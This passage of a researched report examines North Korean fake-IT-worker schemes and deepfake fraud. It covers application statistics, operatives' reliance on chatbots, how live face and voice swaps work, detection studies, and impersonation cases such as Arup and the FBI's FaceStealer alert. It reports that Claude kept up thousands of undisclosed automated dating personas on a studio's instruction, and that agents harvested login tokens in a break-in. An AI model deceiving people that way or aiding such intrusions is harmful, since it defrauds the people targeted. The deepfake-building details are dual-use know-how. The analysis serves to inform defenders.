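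Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* (June 2026) reports how many applications the cell submitted and how many offers it received between December 2024 and September 2025. Lagonsin's *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids* (2026) adds the number of interviews.

| Step | Whole cell | Average per operative | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 | – |
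| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 | 13% |
| Job offers | 76 | 3.5 | 0.35% |

The 0.35% figure in the Nisos report is the rate from interview to offer, not from application to offer as Nisos describes it. About 0.05% of applications led to an offer, or one in 2,200. If each application took fifteen minutes by hand, a single offer would take about 550 hours of work. The cell's team leaders used CV generators and shared dashboards to keep the number of applications high, and such software makes a very low success rate workable. This is the clearest gain from AI in the process, but it is hard to say how large it is without figures for a cell that worked before chatbots.

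Rubrik (2026), a data-security company that published one Nisos investigator's account, reports that the operative at the top of the cell's leaderboard had 26,688 applications and 5,781 interviews over nine months. That is about 21 interviews a day, weekends included, which seems suspiciously high. Perhaps the cell counted automated screenings and brief exchanges with recruiters, or other people attended many of the interviews. The operatives may also have inflated the figures their managers used to judge them.

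An attacker who will take any remote job can succeed with one offer per 2,200 applications. That rate is of little use against a frontier AI developer, because nobody can apply to the same few companies thousands of times without attracting notice.

### Prompted answers

Before chatbots, an applicant who lacked the knowledge or the English for an interview needed another person's help. AI can now provide some of that help. Okta found facilitators using services that stage mock interviews by webcam and give feedback on the candidate's lighting and conversation. Nisos found operatives practising their accents with specialised apps. During real interviews, they displayed ChatGPT's answers in a transparent layer on the screen so they could read them while looking at the interviewer.

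Nisos had a source in the cell, so its account is better evidence than Okta's inferences from logins. It also shows that the cell still needed people. In some interviews, an American accomplice, whom the operatives called a "native", attended while an operative supplied the technical answers remotely. The cell found natives on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites, often choosing people short of money. It offered some of them half the salary to act as the employee, which it would have had less reason to do if software could have played the role alone.

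Only one interview in 285 led to an offer. Genuine applicants also fail most of their interviews, and the cell's count is doubtful, but these figures are no evidence that prompted answers make a false candidate hard to reject.

### Messages and code after hiring

Once hired, a worker has to answer colleagues, follow discussions and deliver code while posing as someone from another country. Careful records can help. GitLab read the files of a cell in Beijing and found writing samples from the people whose names its members used, along with notes on those people's temperaments. The cell kept these so that one member could take over another's project.

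A chatbot makes such substitutions easier. Microsoft reports that workers use AI to translate documents, draft replies, keep a consistent tone and answer technical questions outside their field. Okta saw facilitators sign into services that combine many personas' phone, email and chat accounts on one screen, with translation and summaries.

Anthropic (2025) published a breakdown of how accounts linked to the scheme used its Claude models. Frontend development, which builds the parts of a website that visitors see, made up 61% of the activity. Scripting and general programming made up 26%, interview preparation 10%, and backend work on servers 3%. Anthropic judged about 80% of the usage consistent with holding a job, so these users relied on the models much more for doing jobs than for getting them. But writing software takes far more exchanges with a chatbot than writing a cover letter, so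 these percentages of activity may understate how much the models helped users get hired.

As of 2025, AI had not replaced hired help here either. Some of the operatives Nisos watched passed their work to people they called bidders, and Rubrik reports that the overflow went to subcontractors in India, the Philippines and Nigeria. When Nisos told one chief executive that an employee was a North Korean operative, the executive already knew something was wrong, because the employee had vanished and a developer in India was demanding $10,000 in back pay for building an entire app.

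### Whether AI has replaced the training

Anthropic drew a much stronger conclusion from its logs, writing that the operators did not appear able to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude, yet were passing technical interviews and satisfying their employers. North Korea used to train its workers for years at elite universities, which in Anthropic's view probably limited how many it could deploy. The company concluded that AI has effectively removed that limit.

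If an untrained person with a chatbot could hold a programming job, that would matter more for weaker attackers than anything else AI does in the scheme. A criminal gang can already buy an identity and pay someone to host a laptop. It has no school to train programmers, but with AI it would not need one.

Anthropic illustrates the dependence with prompts it labels "simulated", which ask how to use Outlook, how to check whether a programming language is installed, and what a smiley means. Readers cannot judge the original prompts, but if the examples are faithful, the operators had serious gaps in their knowledge for professional engineers. Okta also describes the workers as minimally skilled, and saw candidates sign into free courses that teach only the basics of a programming language.

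An AI company can see what people ask its model to do, but not what they could have done without it. A competent programmer with a monthly quota has good reason to hand over routine work, as many honest programmers do. The company also can't easily tell how many people share an account. The person asking about Outlook may be a newcomer to a team, while an experienced colleague does the harder work without the model and so doesn't appear in the logs.

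Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and private exchanges of intelligence, then looked for more like them. That method could easily over-represent operators who were careless or dependent on AI, and it would miss anyone who used another company's model or none. Anthropic refers to "a large number of accounts" but doesn't give the number. The evidence that some operators relied on AI for basic tasks is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about North Korea's workforce as a whole.

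Anthropic's full report cites public reporting for the claim that the operators held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, but its website summary (Anthropic, 2025) presents this as the company's own discovery. A log may contain a user's code and even a manager's complaint about it, but it cannot show whether the employer was eventually satisfied, or whether the person typing was the one who had passed the interview.

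A better test of whether the workers depend on AI would be what happens when they lose access to it. Some of Didenko's customers lost jobs soon after his arrest, which is good evidence that they had needed him. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but doesn't report that any workers lost jobs as a result, and they could have switched to a competitor's model.

What is known about North Korea also suggests that training was not the bottleneck. The country has roughly 30,000 computing students but, by the monitoring team's conservative figures, at most 3,200 IT workers. Many of those students may not be good enough or may lack English, but the country still seems to have had more programmers than it could place. Work permits, usable identities and computers in the right country are more likely constraints, and a chatbot doesn't provide them.

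OpenAI has made more cautious claims about misuse in general. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a later update in which the company found that most bad actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive capabilities. That judgement covers hackers as well as false applicants, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's.

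AI has probably lowered the skill needed for routine web development, though these reports don't measure by how much. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so Anthropic's claim may well be truer now than it was then. But the logs were mostly about web pages and scripts, so they are weak evidence that an untrained person could pass for a research engineer at a frontier AI developer, where colleagues would expect original ideas and a detailed defence of them.

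AI companies' logs may also become less informative over time. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that by the following year false employees would run models on their own machines, where AI companies could not monitor them. Some attackers in other fields already do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a defence researcher in China who used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network. If AI companies report fewer false employees in future, the workers may have stopped using AI, or they may have switched to models the companies cannot monitor.

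### How many jobs one person can hold

By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A worker who can hand over whole tasks could in principle hold many more jobs, limited by the hours of work that AI can't take over. If each job still takes *m* hours of meetings and *s* hours of other work a week, someone who works *H* hours a week can hold at most *H* / (*m* + *s*) jobs.

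A 40-hour job might consist of 5 hours of meetings and 35 hours of coding and messages. Someone who works 60 hours a week can hold one and a half such jobs unaided. If AI cuts the 35 hours to 4 hours of giving instructions and checking results, that person can hold between six and seven (60/9). If AI eliminates the 35 hours entirely, the limit is twelve (60/5), because meetings then fill the week. Meetings would start to conflict well before that, since several American employers may schedule them at the same time. Rubrik reports that members of the Nisos cell had to decide among themselves who would handle each meeting.

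That cell seems to have been limited more by how many jobs its operatives could get than by how much work they could do. They received an average of 3.5 offers each in nine months. If every offer had led to a job that lasted three months, each operative would on average have held little more than one job at a time, and some jobs ended within days. The more successful operatives held several jobs at once, but for the typical one, faster coding would have freed up time without adding much to their wages.

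The accounts of the Beijing cell provide a rough check on whether AI has made the workers more productive. The cell sold freelance software development, and its manager recorded $1.64 million in income between early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the third quarter of 2025. If AI had multiplied what each member could earn, income should have risen, but it was highest in the first half of 2022 and lowest in the final quarter on record. Members still brought in more than $11,000 each that quarter. GitLab suggests that growing public awareness of the workers may explain the decline. Clients with access to the same AI may also have needed fewer freelancers. The check is rough because the cell had only about eight members and might have earned even less without AI.

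None of these cases shows an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision, doing nearly all the work of a false employee. Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, largely because agents were still unreliable and risky. It did see one North Korean group use agents to build fake company websites and set up their servers, but the purpose was to spread malicious software.

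Anthropic's 2026 report shows that agents can do most of the work in other crimes. In one break-in, they did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The lack of a similar case in false employment may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of detecting one. An employer who receives working code from a remote programmer cannot easily tell how much of it the programmer wrote, and honest employees use agents too.

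The closest parallel in the same report is a network of dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio instructed the model never to disclose that the personas were automated. Claude kept up these false characters in writing for weeks, which is also much of what a false employee has to do between meetings. The studio still recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, and paid them to do what Claude could not, including appearing on live video calls.

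## Live face and voice substitution in job interviews

Real-time deepfakes might replace the people the dating studio and the Nisos cell paid to take part in live calls. If they do so reliably, AI can perform a false identity as well as create one, which is the second half of the argument's second premise.

In June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the FBI warned that criminals were using real-time deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs, according to Frankovits and Mirsky's *Discussion Paper* (2023). Frankovits and Mirsky already thought that even novices could make deepfakes. It is harder to establish how often a live deepfake gets past an interviewer.

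### How a real-time deepfake works

A human operator still sits in front of a camera and talks. In each frame, software finds the operator's face and landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A neural network then generates another face with the same pose and expression. The software blends this face into the frame, usually leaving the operator's hair, neck and surroundings unchanged. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) describes the last step, in which the software passes the result to the video-calling program as if it came from a camera. To keep up with video at 30 frames a second, the software must finish a frame about every 33 milliseconds.

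The program must also specify which face the network draws. Some programs use a model trained on one particular face. Others compute a numerical description of a face from one or a few photographs, so the operator can switch to another face by supplying a different picture.

Voice conversion works similarly. Software separates a person's words and delivery from the qualities that make their voice recognisable, replaces those qualities with another speaker's, and rebuilds the sound. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that live systems now do this with a delay of under a tenth of a second. The paper describes text-to-speech, which builds speech from written words, as unsuitable for live fraud because it loses the finer intonation of a real speaker.

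Converted speech can keep the operator's pacing, pauses and phrasing (*Defense Against Synthetic Speech*, 2026). This makes it sound natural in conversation, but it also preserves the operator's hesitations and awkward sentences. Voice conversion doesn't enable operators to speak a language they don't know.

A false applicant has less use for a cloned voice than someone impersonating a colleague does, because the interviewer has never heard the applicant before. Voice conversion might still help the applicant match the sex or age on a stolen document, or apply again under another name.

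### The 70-minute experiment

In 2025 Unit 42 tested how quickly a beginner could create a deepfake job candidate. One researcher with no experience of image manipulation and little knowledge of deepfakes did it in 70 minutes, using free software and an AI search engine. The computer was five years old, with a consumer graphics card bought in late 2020.

The researcher created each candidate from a single portrait of a computer-generated person, and switched portraits to become another candidate. Unit 42 suggests that changing clothes and background as well could be enough to interview with the same hiring manager again. The researcher spent most of the time getting the altered picture into the calling software, rather than generating the face. With a little more time and a much more powerful graphics card, Unit 42 produced a sharper and more convincing version.

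The experiment is good evidence that even RAND's weakest class of attacker, with several days and $1,000, has ample time and money to create a live deepfake. It is much weaker evidence that the deepfake would fool an interviewer, because Unit 42 reports no test on an unsuspecting interviewer and judged for itself that the result was passable. The beginner also worked for a security company, and probably found unfamiliar software less daunting than most people would.

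Voices appear to be at least as quick to fake as faces. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, says its staff built a real-time voice clone in roughly 15 minutes at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, using basic open-source tools and ordinary hardware. The staff were specialists, so this is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

### Which faults have shrunk

Unit 42's false interviewee had four visible faults, and each follows from the way the software works.

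Fast head movements blur or hide facial landmarks, so the new face slips out of place. A hand passing in front of the face disrupts the tracking, and the software may draw the new face over the hand or rebuild the covered part badly. When the light changes suddenly, the generated face changes slightly differently from the skin around it, and the mismatch shows at the edges. Processing delays the picture, and if the sound arrives sooner, the lips no longer match the words.

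The visual flaws in a live face swap matter little while a candidate sits still and looks at the camera. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reports creating a live fake that ran at 35 frames a second with negligible distortion, as long as the face stayed frontal. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) reports that newer generators have removed much of the flicker between frames and can imitate blinking, although its review is not limited to live calls.

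*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of live face swaps. Six volunteers completed 108 live sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with swapped ones. The swaps imitated 24 people and came from two publicly available programs, one using models trained on particular faces and the other using reference photographs. An existing detector, not trained on either program's output, scored every session while the volunteers held still and then while they moved, changed expression or covered part of their faces.

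The researchers measured how often the detector rated a randomly chosen swapped session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 50%. The detector reached 87.8% when the volunteers held still and 98.8% across the movements. In October 2026, movement still made swaps easier to detect, at least for software.

Covering the face, which Unit 42 called the most effective test in 2025, was no longer a dependable way to expose a face swap. When Firc and colleagues tested a face-swapping program that worked from photographs, the detector's score fell from 91.0% when the volunteers held still to 84.0% when they covered part of their faces. This was probably because the program had a function that recognised objects in front of the face and left them out of the swap, but the researchers could not be sure because they never ran it with that function switched off.

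The detector scored higher against both programs when volunteers turned or leaned their heads, but with only six volunteers the improvement could be due to chance. All the sessions took place in diffuse daylight, so the study did not test sudden changes in lighting.

Delay is still a sign of live face substitution, and some of what used to appear as visual flaws now appears as delay. Volunteers with swapped faces typically took about a second longer to complete each action than they did with their own faces, and the difference was clearest when they covered their faces. A bad internet connection also causes delay, so this sign is easier for software to use than for an interviewer.

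### Interviews that employers have described

The fullest account comes from Vidoc Security Lab, a start-up that uses AI to find flaws in code. It met two deepfaked candidates within about two months. Lyons, who reported the story for The Register in February 2025, describes the company as based in San Francisco, while Unit 42 calls it a Polish AI company.

The first candidate, in December 2024, had a Polish name and claimed to live in Poland. This person passed an initial screening and two coding interviews. Dawid Moczadło, one of the founders, told Lyons that the answers were good enough that he wanted to hire the person, and that the company had spent more than five hours on the application. He had noticed a strong Asian accent but gave the candidate the benefit of the doubt.

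The deception ended at the final stage, when the candidate's video was blurry and out of sync with the speech. The candidate blamed a bad connection. According to Vidoc Security Lab's *Fake Engineer*, the other founder then asked about previous jobs and the country the candidate claimed to come from. The candidate answered poorly, the camera froze, and the founder ended the call.

The second candidate called himself Bratislav and claimed to be a Serbian engineer with nine years' experience. His LinkedIn profile had about 500 connections. He got through a first call without video by saying his camera was broken. When he appeared on video on 4 February 2025, his face looked nothing like his LinkedIn photograph. It closely resembled that of Sławomir Mentzen, a well-known Polish politician. He paused before answering questions, and his answers sounded like bullet points read from ChatGPT.

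Moczadło asked the candidate to put a hand in front of his face. The candidate refused, according to Lyons and CBS News, and Moczadło hung up. Vidoc Security Lab's own article also reports the refusal but later says Moczadło made him wave.

Unit 42 reports that the interviewers suspected one person was behind both candidates, partly because the second seemed more confident in the technical interview, as if he had taken it before. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Unit 42 also found that details of the case matched the known habits of North Korean IT workers.

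Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices and video, interviewed a deepfake candidate it named Ivan X. Computer Weekly's *Meet the deepfake fraudster who applied to work at a deepfake specialist* reports that Pindrop's software flagged him during the interview because his lips and voice did not match and he paused unnaturally after an unexpected technical question. Eight days later, Ivan applied again through another recruiter, with the same name and credentials but a different face. Pindrop interviewed him out of curiosity.

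In January 2026, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, an AI security start-up, interviewed a candidate whom a stranger had recommended on LinkedIn. The candidate took 30 to 45 seconds to turn on the camera, appeared with an oddly soft face in front of a virtual background, and laughed when asked about their career. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) reports that a detection company later put the chance of a face swap at 95%. Dominic Forrest of iProov, another security company, thought the attempt looked too careless for a North Korean operation. If he is right, attackers less capable than a state are already trying this.

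The video image raised suspicion in most of these interviews, but the candidates also had problems that a better image would not have fixed. Their accents did not match their claimed identities, or they could not talk about the places and employers on their CVs. The first Vidoc candidate should worry employers most, because this person had both problems and still reached the final stage by giving good technical answers.

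### Whose face the interviewer sees

A swapped face can simply disguise the applicant, show an invented person or copy a real one. Journalists call all three deepfakes, but each gets past a different check.

A deepfake used only as a mask keeps the operator from being recognized, which Unit 42 thinks is a large part of its appeal to North Korean workers. One operator can interview for the same job several times, and recordings don't show a face that could end up on an FBI wanted notice. But a mask does not match any document. Anyone who looked at Bratislav's LinkedIn profile could see that it didn't match the politician's face he wore in the interview.

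An operator can make an invented face match the application by putting the same portrait on the CV, the online profiles and a forged identity card. An interviewer who compares the card with the face on screen will then see a match. Checking the card against the supposed issuer's records exposes the forgery, because those records will hold a different photograph or none.

The most ambitious and difficult form of substitution is imitating the real owner of a stolen identity. A good imitation would match the owner's genuine documents and public photographs, and could even convince a former colleague of the owner. It is difficult because it can be compared with the real person. Firc and colleagues matched their volunteers to target faces by sex and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably spoils a face swap. An operator can therefore use some stolen identities more convincingly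 than others.

Some evidence suggests that a deepfake impersonates someone more convincingly than a human look-alike does. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers found it easier to tell look-alikes from the real person than to spot deepfakes. The recordings were silent, so the experiment did not test whether either could convince someone in conversation.

Two attempts to impersonate real people failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the documents. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* describes candidates who applied to a cryptocurrency company as two real Mexican engineers. One candidate's mouth stayed shut while he spoke, and neither candidate knew any Spanish. In Japan in 2026, a suspected deepfake applicant withdrew when the employer required in-person attendance. Later checks linked the identity to a real executive, according to Ho and colleagues.

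Some employers make none of these comparisons. Matt Moynahan, who runs the detection company GetReal Security, told Computer Weekly about a large company that interviewed an African-American candidate and then failed to notice that an Asian person had turned up to do the job. Live face-swapping is most useful against employers who look at the candidate but not very closely, since a proxy interviewee can fool a careless employer without a deepfake and a careful employer may notice the swap.

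### How well people and software detect fakes

No published study appears to have measured how often interviewers notice a swapped face during a live call. The closest experiments use recordings, and most ask participants to identify the fakes, which gives them a warning that an interviewer would not normally get.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared people with 95 software detectors on two sets of clips, one from a standard collection and one showing volunteers doing everyday things at home. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) also asked viewers how confident they were. For voices, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online guessing game, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of imaginary scam calls.

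| Study | Recordings | People | Correct answers by people | Correct answers by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postiglione and colleagues | Home videos, half with swapped faces | 100 | 78.4% | 53.7% |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Standard collection of YouTube clips, half fake | 100 | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Real and deepfake videos | 195 | 79% of real, 72% of fake | Not tested |
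| Müller and Choong | Real voices and fakes from 138 systems | 1,768 | 64.1% of real, 71.2% of fake | 94.5% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Scam-call openings of 10–15 seconds, half AI | 22 | 37.5% | Not tested |

Viewers in the two video studies missed roughly a quarter of the fakes and did not know when they were wrong. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, they were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos. Postiglione and colleagues found that people mostly erred by believing fakes, while software mostly erred by rejecting real videos.

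When Postiglione and colleagues combined about six people's ratings of each home video, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 92.8%. An interview panel might get a similar but smaller benefit, because its members influence one another and all hear the same excuse about the connection.

People probably do worse when they haven't been warned about deepfakes. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes an older British experiment in which people who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something odd as people whose set included a deepfake. When participants were asked to pick the fake from five videos, only 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. These results are so far below the 2026 ones that they suggest the choice of clips matters a great deal, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate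 of an interviewer's chance of catching a false candidate.

People are worse at spotting fake photographs than fake videos. In *Is this real?*, people judged photographs at close to chance, while two programs scored about 97% and 79%, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. On videos, about 1,900 people did better than the software. A recruiter is therefore more likely to be fooled by the picture on a CV than by the face on a video call. The University of Florida (2026) reports that people in a good mood were worse at spotting fake videos, perhaps because they were more trusting. An interviewer who likes a candidate may also be worse at spotting a fake.

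Müller and Choong found that players recognised fake voices about as well as players of the same game had in 2021, although the fakes had improved. Accuracy on real voices, however, fell from 72.7% to 64.1% as players became more suspicious of everybody. They did worst with fakes from commercial services, catching 61.3%. Both figures for fakes are probably a little low, because the game showed people the most deceptive systems more often. The scam-call result is even worse than guessing, but 22 listeners are too few to support a firm conclusion.

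An interviewer also hears a candidate's voice for the first time, with nothing to compare it to. Most experiments test listeners under the same conditions, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) warns that the results may not apply to listeners who know the speaker well. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that being good at recognising fake faces does not make someone good at recognising fake voices, so a company cannot simply put whoever is best at spotting one kind of fake in charge of hiring.

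Detection software has done better on live video than the table might suggest. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reported a method based on where people looked during two-person calls, which was right 82.5% of the time. The full system built by Firc and colleagues, which also checked whether people completed the requested gestures, was right in 94.4% of sessions. It accepted 2 of the 72 swapped faces and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones.

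These conditions favored the software. The volunteers sat close to a good camera in daylight, and the video went directly to the researchers' server. People in video interviews also sit facing the camera, but calling programs compress the picture, which can erase the traces that detectors look for. The software's poor results on home videos show how far accuracy can fall when conditions change.

Even 94.4% accuracy would cause problems in ordinary hiring. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them use a swap. At the error rates of Firc and colleagues, the system would flag nearly all 10, but also about 110 honest applicants, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would lose many good candidates, and one who learned to ignore the alarms would gain nothing from them. Ho and colleagues point out that detecting a fake prevents harm only if it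 changes what the recipient does. Vidoc, for example, noticed the accent long before the deception ended.

### The interviews nobody has written about

Almost all the published accounts describe interviews in which the employer noticed the deepfake, because an employer who does not notice one cannot report it. The accounts come mostly from security companies, whose staff know what to look for and whose products benefit from the publicity. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Pindrop's chief executive, thinks his company sees so many false candidates because it is looking for them.

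Seven published failures are consistent with interviewers catching 70% of live swaps and missing three, or catching 10% and missing 63. The faults visible in published videos also can't show what a typical swap looks like, because the best swaps are the least likely to be noticed.

Some deepfaked candidates appear to have been hired. After Vidoc told its story, dozens of companies contacted it with similar ones, and Vidoc Security Lab says a few admitted that they had realised something was wrong only after hiring the person. It doesn't name those companies or say how many there were. Bettina Liporazzi, a recruiter who met a deepfaked candidate, recognised some of the warning signs only in hindsight. McGlauflin (2025) reports that the same candidate had contacted her two years earlier, and that another had sent her suspiciously similar messages on the same days in both years.

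Surveys don't reliably show how common deepfake candidates are. *How a failed job interview reveals a troubling new trend* (Morse, 2025) cites one in which 17% of hiring managers reported deepfake candidates, but that figure misses candidates who fooled the manager and may include honest ones whose webcams made them look strange. Pindrop found about 100 false identities among 827 applications for one job (Fortune, 2025), but Computer Weekly reports that it closely examined only 300 of the applications. The share of false identities could be an eighth or a third, depending on how Pindrop chose the 300. Neither figure shows how many applicants swapped their faces on a call, because Pindrop counted false identities in written applications.

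Criminal cases are biased in the opposite direction. They concern workers who did get hired, but investigators find laptops and bank records more readily than recordings of interviews. The published accounts of Chapman's and Wang's operations do not attribute any of the jobs their workers won to live face-swapping, though some of the workers may have used it. The cases do show that a false applicant could often get hired without it.

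Interviews take a few hours, but an insider hired using a face or voice swap may have to keep it up in weekly video meetings with colleagues. If each meeting carried an independent 5% chance that somebody would notice, the insider would have a 51% chance of going undetected for three months and a 26% chance for six. Those odds might improve as colleagues got used to the face and became less observant, and they would improve much more if the employer let people keep their cameras off.

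## Impersonating someone who is already trusted

In the best-known deepfake fraud, criminals stole about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024 by impersonating trusted colleagues, rather than by getting a false employee hired. They received bank transfers for a week but gained no access to Arup's systems, so it is easy to draw the wrong lesson about hiring from this case.

### Borrowed authority and earned access

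An impersonator uses the authority a trusted person already has, while a false applicant starts with none. This affects what the attacker must forge, who can notice, and how much access the attacker gains and for how long.

| | Impersonating a trusted person | Placing a false employee |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must forge | The face, voice or account of one real person whom the target knows | A name, papers and a work history, plus the ability to do the job |
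| Who can notice | The target, and the real person as soon as anyone asks them | Recruiters, referees, payroll staff, managers and colleagues |
| What the attacker gains | Whatever the target can do or approve | The accounts, equipment and conversations that come with the post |
| How long it lasts | Minutes or days, unless the attacker leaves with a password or a foothold in a computer | Until the employee leaves or someone finds out, often months |

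### How Arup lost HK$200 million

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. Kong's *Everyone looked real* reports that the message concerned a secret transaction and looked like phishing, which tricks people into giving up money or passwords. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call that seemed to include the chief financial officer and other staff.

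Police later said that everyone on the call except the employee was fake. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the message had invited him to an encrypted meeting with four to six colleagues. The supposed chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and telling him where to send money, then left in a hurry. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

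The fraudsters used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls as well as the group meeting, and they told other employees of the company to attend it. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, and the police received a report on 29 January.

The police described the case to journalists in early February without naming the company, and said they had made no arrests. Arup identified itself as the victim in May. The firm confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, and said the fraud had not affected its financial stability or operations, in a statement quoted in ITV News' *British engineering giant Arup victim of £20m deepfake scam* (2024). Its chief information officer later said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the criminals had not compromised any systems or affected any data. He called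 the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and doubted that it was strictly a cyberattack. The investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

### Whether the video was live

As far as the Hong Kong authorities could establish, the employee watched prerecorded deepfakes of his colleagues, although many retellings leave the impression that he talked with live ones. At the February briefing, a police superintendent said the fraudsters had recorded the videos beforehand and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The fullest official account is the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply that the Secretary for Security gave a legislator that June. It does not name Arup, but the date, the sum and the British chief financial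 officer all match.

In that account, the fraudsters downloaded public video clips and recordings of the chief financial officer's voice and used them to fabricate the meeting in advance. The employee and the fraudster had "actually no interaction" during the meeting. The fraudster ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining orders by instant message. The only part that neither the police nor the government has explained is how the criminals produced the one-to-one video calls.

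A recording could pass for a live meeting because the supposed speaker was senior to the employee. A police inspector told reporters that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and that they pretend to be too busy to take questions. In May 2024, fraudsters used the same approach again on an employee of a trading company. Someone posing as a chief financial officer contacted the employee over WhatsApp and then held a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The police believe the fraudster played altered footage from the internet during the call. The impostor used the meeting to tell the employee to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account.

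Hong Kong has recorded very few such cases. The Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies* reports three deepfake frauds in the first eleven months of 2024, while the police recorded 31,843 technology crimes in the same months of 2023. The true number of deepfake frauds is probably higher, since a victim who never learns that a voice was synthetic will report an ordinary fraud. But the city's biggest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025, at HK$145 million, involved a deepfake of someone the victim knew, according to The Standard.

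### A voice on the telephone

Unlike the fraudsters in Hong Kong, who avoided conversation, a caller who imitates a voice on the telephone has to talk with the target. One such fraud took place several years before ChatGPT was released.

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. He recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive did. The caller rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money. When he rang a third time that day to ask for another payment, the executive refused, having noticed that the reimbursement had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number.

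The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) presents the use of AI as a fact, but on thin evidence from a fraud expert at the firm's insurer. He believed the criminals had used commercial voice software, having copied his own voice with such a product and thought the result sounded real. His test makes voice cloning plausible in 2019 but does not rule out a good human mimic. Investigators identified no suspects who might have revealed how the voice was imitated.

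A similar call failed at the car maker Ferrari in July 2024. An executive received WhatsApp messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that the messages came from an unfamiliar number and that the voice on the call that followed exactly matched Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said the number was different because the deal was secret, and asked for a currency transaction. The executive noticed faint mechanical intonations and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. People familiar with the episode described the voice as a deepfake, but Ferrari declined to comment and nobody has published a recording.

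The executive's question worked because it drew on a past he shared with Vigna. An interviewer has no such history with an applicant and can only test them on what they have written about themselves, which a careful impostor will have learned. Such questions also fail against an attacker who has read the real person's messages, as North Korean hackers now routinely do before they call.

### The fake meetings the FBI described

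On 12 November 2026 the FBI published an alert about a scheme it calls FaceStealer. North Korean state hackers had used it to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. That is about $267 million a year, not far below the low estimate of what all of North Korea's IT workers earned in 2024, which is $350 million.

The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who use the messaging account, typically on Telegram, of someone they have already robbed. Writing as that person, they invite a contact to catch up or discuss an investment, and they use old chats to make the invitation fit. They send a link to a copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams on their own server. When the contact joins, the hackers play webcam footage of the earlier victim, often beside footage of other people so that the meeting looks full.

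The supposed friend then types a message claiming that the sound isn't working and the others can't hear the contact. This pretext also gives the people on the screen a reason not to answer. The message includes a supposed fix, either an update to click on or code to paste into the computer, which installs malicious software. Meanwhile the page has been recording the contact's webcam, and the hackers can use that recording to deceive the contact's friends.

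Most of the faces are therefore real. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) describes an FBI alert, which says the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine footage of victims. The method already worked without AI, but the hackers have begun to use AI, which the alert calls "super intelligence", to make videos of well-known figures in the industry whose webcams they have not recorded.

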